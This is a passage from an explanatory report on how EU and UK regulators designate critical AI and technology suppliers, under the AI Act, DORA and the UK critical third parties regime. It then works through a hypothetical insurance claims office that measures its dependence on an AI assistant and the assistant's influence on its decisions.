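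## How can an organisation or a regulator assess a system's position?

A regulator deciding which AI suppliers to watch has to rely on registers of contracts, counts of users and judgements about how hard a supplier would be to replace, because it can't send test letters to every office first. European authorities now do this under three sets of rules. The EU's AI Act covers AI models. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) and the UK's regime for critical third parties cover suppliers to banks, insurers and other financial firms.

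| | EU AI Act | DORA | UK regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| What authorities designate | AI models | Technology suppliers to finance | Suppliers of any service to finance |
| Criteria close to centrality | Registered business users and end users | Number and importance of the firms that rely on the supplier | Number and type of the firms it serves |
| Criteria close to dependence | None | How hard it is to replace the supplier or move data away | How essential the services are, and whether substitutes exist |
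| Criteria close to influence | None | None | None |
| Known designations | No published list found | 19 companies | 9 companies |

### Counting a model's users

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks. If such a model poses "systemic risk", its provider has extra duties, such as testing it for dangerous behaviour and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk, using the criteria in Annex XIII.

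Most of these criteria concern the model itself, such as its size, training data and test results, but two concern its reach. Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and it also lists the number of registered end users. *Recital 111*, on the European Commission's website, explains that the Commission has to weigh all the criteria together, so having 10,000 business users isn't decisive by itself.

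The EU has more than 30 million businesses, so a model can pass this threshold with about one in 3,000 of them. The criterion counts access, so a firm that registered once and never used the model counts the same as an insurer that runs its claims department on it. It also misses indirect users. A software vendor that builds the model into a product for 5,000 clinics is one business user, and the clinics probably never register with the model's provider. Businesses can also download an open model without registering.

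*Article 52* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, but the Commission doesn't appear to have done so yet. Its enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set covered the safety of models and how providers monitor them once they are on the market. The Commission didn't name the companies.

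ChatGPT's reach has already brought it extra duties under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. Net.hr's *Komisija ChatGPT-ju, Redditu i Robloxu odredila status* (2026) reports that the Commission designated it a very large online search engine because it had reported an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until the end of December to meet these duties, which include assessing the service's effects on elections, children and users' mental health. Of all these laws, this one comes closest to requiring an assessment of influence, but the duties apply to ChatGPT and not to a housing office's assistant built on the same model.

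### Critical suppliers to finance in the EU

DORA requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for computing and communication services. The European authorities for banks, insurers and securities markets collect these registers and use them to identify critical suppliers. HSF Kramer's *European supervisory authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA* attributes the method to Article 31 of DORA.

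Article 31 sets out four considerations for the authorities. The first is how much a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, given the number of firms that use it and the assets they hold. The second is how important those firms are to the financial system, and the third is whether firms rely on the supplier for critical functions. The fourth is whether there is a real alternative and how difficult it would be to move data and work to it. The third consideration includes reliance through subcontractors, so a bank can be counted as relying on a company it has never dealt with. Including this indirect reliance comes closer to measuring downstream reach than the AI Act's count of registered users does.

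The authorities published the first list on 18 November 2025, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). It names 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, SAP and Bloomberg. The list still had 19 companies in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*. None of them mainly develops AI models.

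### Critical third parties in the UK

In the UK, HM Treasury decides which suppliers to designate as critical third parties. Under the legal test set out in its *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024), it may designate a supplier only if it thinks that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the financial system, or confidence in it. It must consider how essential the services are, and how many firms and what types of firm use them.

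Three regulators normally make the recommendations: the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Their 2024 document, *The Regulators’ approach to the oversight of critical third parties*, explains how they choose. They look first at concentration, across the financial system and within parts of it, and give more weight to firms that are themselves important to the system. They then ask how trouble at the supplier could spread to financial services, and how fast. Finally, they consider other factors, such as whether other suppliers exist and have spare capacity, and how risky it would be to move to them or bring the work in-house.

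A service can be vital to one firm without being systemic in this sense. The regulators also cite the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from the major economies, as saying that concentration doesn't automatically create systemic risk. A heavily used supplier may be easy to replace, or its failure may do little harm.

The UK's first designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names subsidiaries of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, all of which sell cloud services. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). BlackRock's Aladdin platform manages investments for other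 institutions. Form3 processes payments for banks and runs its service on several clouds at once, so that payments continue if one cloud fails. This makes banks less dependent on any single cloud company, but the Treasury designated Form3 because it judged that a failure there could itself threaten the financial system.

According to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*, MPs on the Treasury Committee had already recommended in January that the Treasury designate the AI and cloud providers critical to finance. After the July announcement, the committee said that the government might later need to designate specific AI firms.

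### Why the law names companies, and what that misses

The Treasury's document states that the Treasury designates companies, although the regime is about the services they provide. There are good reasons to designate companies, which can answer questions, pay fines and still exist in five years. The Treasury expects a designation to take about six months from the regulators' recommendation, and OpenAI gave about six months' notice before it retired GPT-5. If the Treasury designated models, some might be retired before it had finished.

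The disadvantage is that a list of companies shows little about which models financial firms rely on. Amazon and Google both resell Anthropic's Claude. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon has a contract with a designated company, but Anthropic itself isn't designated. The bank also can't tell from the list whether Amazon's designation covers the models Amazon resells, because the Treasury tells the supplier by letter which of its services are material. The regulators can look at companies further up the chain if a systemic service depends on them. They may also ask a designated supplier about a service that isn't systemic yet but could become so if firms adopt it quickly, which might well apply to an AI model.

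A provider can also replace a model while the company, the contract and the designation stay the same. The UK rules are about operational resilience, which means keeping a service running and restoring it quickly when it fails. They probably would not cover an assistant that never goes down but leads twenty insurers to refuse the same kind of flood claim. A list of companies also would not help much with mistakes that models from different providers share.

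The regulators don't usually recommend suppliers whose resilience they already supervise, and they leave out companies that provide services only within their own group. A banking group could therefore run all its lending on one model that its own subsidiary maintains without the model appearing in this regime. Regulators would have to find it through their ordinary supervision of the bank.

### What financial authorities know about reliance on AI

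*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England and FCA, 2024) reports a survey of 118 financial firms. A third of the firms' uses of AI came from outside suppliers, up from 17% in 2022. The three most commonly named suppliers in each category accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers.

These are shares of mentions, so a bank that tries a model on one small project counts as much as a bank that checks every payment with it. The survey also predates most use of AI agents. In it, 46% of firms said they only partially understood the AI they used, often because somebody else had built the model. A firm that doesn't know how its supplier's model works is also unlikely to know what would replace it.

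In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the Financial Stability Board found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked data and common definitions. It suggests asking how critical an outside supplier's service is, how few companies provide it and how easily a firm could switch, which are similar to the questions in the UK regime. In 2024, British regulators relied partly on occasional requests for data and were planning to make firms report their outsourcing contracts in a standard register. A register would show who supplies whom, but only the firms can find out how much work would stop without a supplier and which decisions would change.

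### A claims office

Suppose an insurer's claims office decides 1,000 claims a week. In 920 of them, an AI assistant summarises the file and recommends whether to pay, and a member of staff then decides. The manager collects three figures to find out how much the assistant matters.

The first figure is the assistant's share of claims, 92%. This measures its centrality among this office's claims only. Its share of the money could be much lower. If the 920 claims average £1,500 each, they total £1.38 million. If the other 80 average £50,000 each, they total £4 million, and the assistant handles only about a quarter of the money. The manager would also have to ask the vendor whether other insurers use the same model, because the 92% covers only this office.

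For the second figure, the office switches the assistant off for two days. Staff clear 220 claims instead of the usual 400, or 55%, which is evidence that the office depends on the assistant. The 55% figure slightly understates the loss on claims that normally go through the assistant, because about 32 of the 400 don't. If staff cleared those 32 as usual, they cleared 188 of the other 368, or 51%. The test also leaves a backlog of 180 claims, which will take almost four weeks to clear if the office can handle 50 extra claims a week once the assistant is back.

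As with the housing office's letters, a two-day withdrawal is too short to give a good estimate of the effects of a long one, because staff can put off the hardest claims and haven't yet had time to get faster. If a rival product could be running by the next morning, the office depends on AI far more than on this supplier.

For the third figure, staff decide 200 past cases again without the assistant or its recommendations. Their decisions differ from the recorded ones in 18 cases, or 9%. People also disagree without any AI, so a second colleague decides the same 200 cases unaided, and the two differ in 10 cases, or 5%. If the assistant had no influence, the recorded decisions should differ from the new ones about as often as two colleagues differ. The gap of 4 percentage points is therefore a first estimate of the assistant's influence. At 1,000 claims a week, that would be about 40 decisions.

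### Why the gap is only a rough estimate

The gap comes from eight cases. If the two percentages came from separate samples, the 95% margin of error would be about 5 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 9 points. Because both comparisons use the same cases, the margin could be as small as 3 points, depending on how much the two sets of disagreements overlap. The office might need about 1,250 cases to reduce the margin to 2 points.

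Even with an enormous sample, subtracting one rate of disagreement from the other wouldn't give the number of decisions the assistant changed. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 claims are borderline, and that unaided staff pay half of these more or less at random. Two colleagues will then disagree on 50 claims, or 5%. Now suppose the assistant recommends refusing all borderline claims and staff always agree. Someone who decides the claims again unaided will pay half of the borderline ones, and so will also differ from the record on 50 claims, or 5%. The difference between the two rates is zero, although the assistant has led staff to refuse 50 claims they would otherwise have paid. The manager should therefore also compare the number of claims paid, which in this example is 50 lower in the record than in the unaided decisions.

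The people who decide the cases again don't perfectly represent an office without AI either. They have worked with the assistant, perhaps for years, and may have adopted its habits, which would shrink the gap. They may also have lost practice at reading whole files, which could widen it. They know it is a test, have no claimant on the phone, and may see letters that arrived after the original decision. If the rules on what the policy covers have changed since then, some of the 18 differences have nothing to do with AI.

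The figures also don't show who was right. An experienced assessor could read the 18 disputed files without knowing which outcome was recorded. If the assessor prefers the recorded outcome in most of them, the assistant may be improving decisions.

### What each finding would justify doing

Given the 92% share, the manager should ask the vendor which model and cloud company the assistant uses, how much notice the office would get of a change, and what happens to a claim if the assistant fails halfway through. But that figure alone doesn't justify paying for a second supplier, because an assistant that only corrected spelling could have the same share.

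Staff work at 55% of normal speed without the assistant, which justifies a second supplier, provided the office has tested it on its own files and it doesn't run on the same cloud. A second supplier would protect the office against an outage or a sharp price rise at the first. The slowdown also justifies regular practice without any AI, which would help even if both suppliers failed. If each member of staff worked without the assistant for one day a month, the office would clear about 90 fewer of its roughly 4,000 monthly claims. If this practice raised unaided speed to 70% of normal, a week without AI would leave 300 claims undecided instead of 450.

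The manager could reasonably pay for the second supplier and skip the practice if outages are short and claims can wait. An office that pays for emergency accommodation after fires and floods might decide the other way, because some of its claimants would have nowhere to sleep while they waited.

The 4-point gap justifies changing how staff review recommendations, starting with cheap changes. The office could check a larger random sample and record which way the differences go. For claims where a wrong refusal would do serious harm, staff could write down their own decision before seeing the assistant's. They should also hear the results of these checks, since the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues became more careful only when they learned which advice was wrong. The gap isn't a good reason to add a second supplier, because its model may well make many of the same mistakes.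 The figure is also too uncertain to justify withdrawing the assistant, unless the assessor finds that the assistant causes serious errors.

### How the assessment can mislead

Averaging the office's results into a single score would hide important differences. The assistant's share of claims is 92%, the loss of output without it is 45% and the gap is 4 points, which gives an average of 47. An assistant with a share of 50%, a loss of 46% and a gap of 45 points would also score 47, but the size of that gap should make its office very worried about who gets paid.

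The three figures may not concern the same system. The past cases might date from the spring, when the assistant ran on an older model, while the withdrawal took place in the autumn. The 4 points would then describe a model that the provider has since replaced. Recording the model version with every decision would avoid this problem, if the provider discloses the version.

People also respond to being assessed. If staff know the date of the withdrawal, they can clear the difficult files the week before, and the office will look less dependent than it is. Suppose head office then decides that no assistant may handle more than 80% of claims. The manager can comply by having staff process 120 claims a week without the assistant, but staff may paste those files into a chatbot on their phones. The measured share then falls to 80%, but the office relies on AI as much as before and has less control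 over claimants' data.

The 200 past cases also leave out claimants who gave up before they received a decision. The office could call a sample of these claimants.

An assessment of one office can also miss a risk that many offices share. Suppose thirty claims offices like this one all choose the same second supplier, each after a careful test. If the first supplier fails, 27,600 extra claims a week will reach the second, which may have tested its systems with only a tenth of that number. This is why British regulators ask whether alternative suppliers have enough capacity. No office could answer that from its own records, because the answer depends on the other twenty-nine offices' plans.
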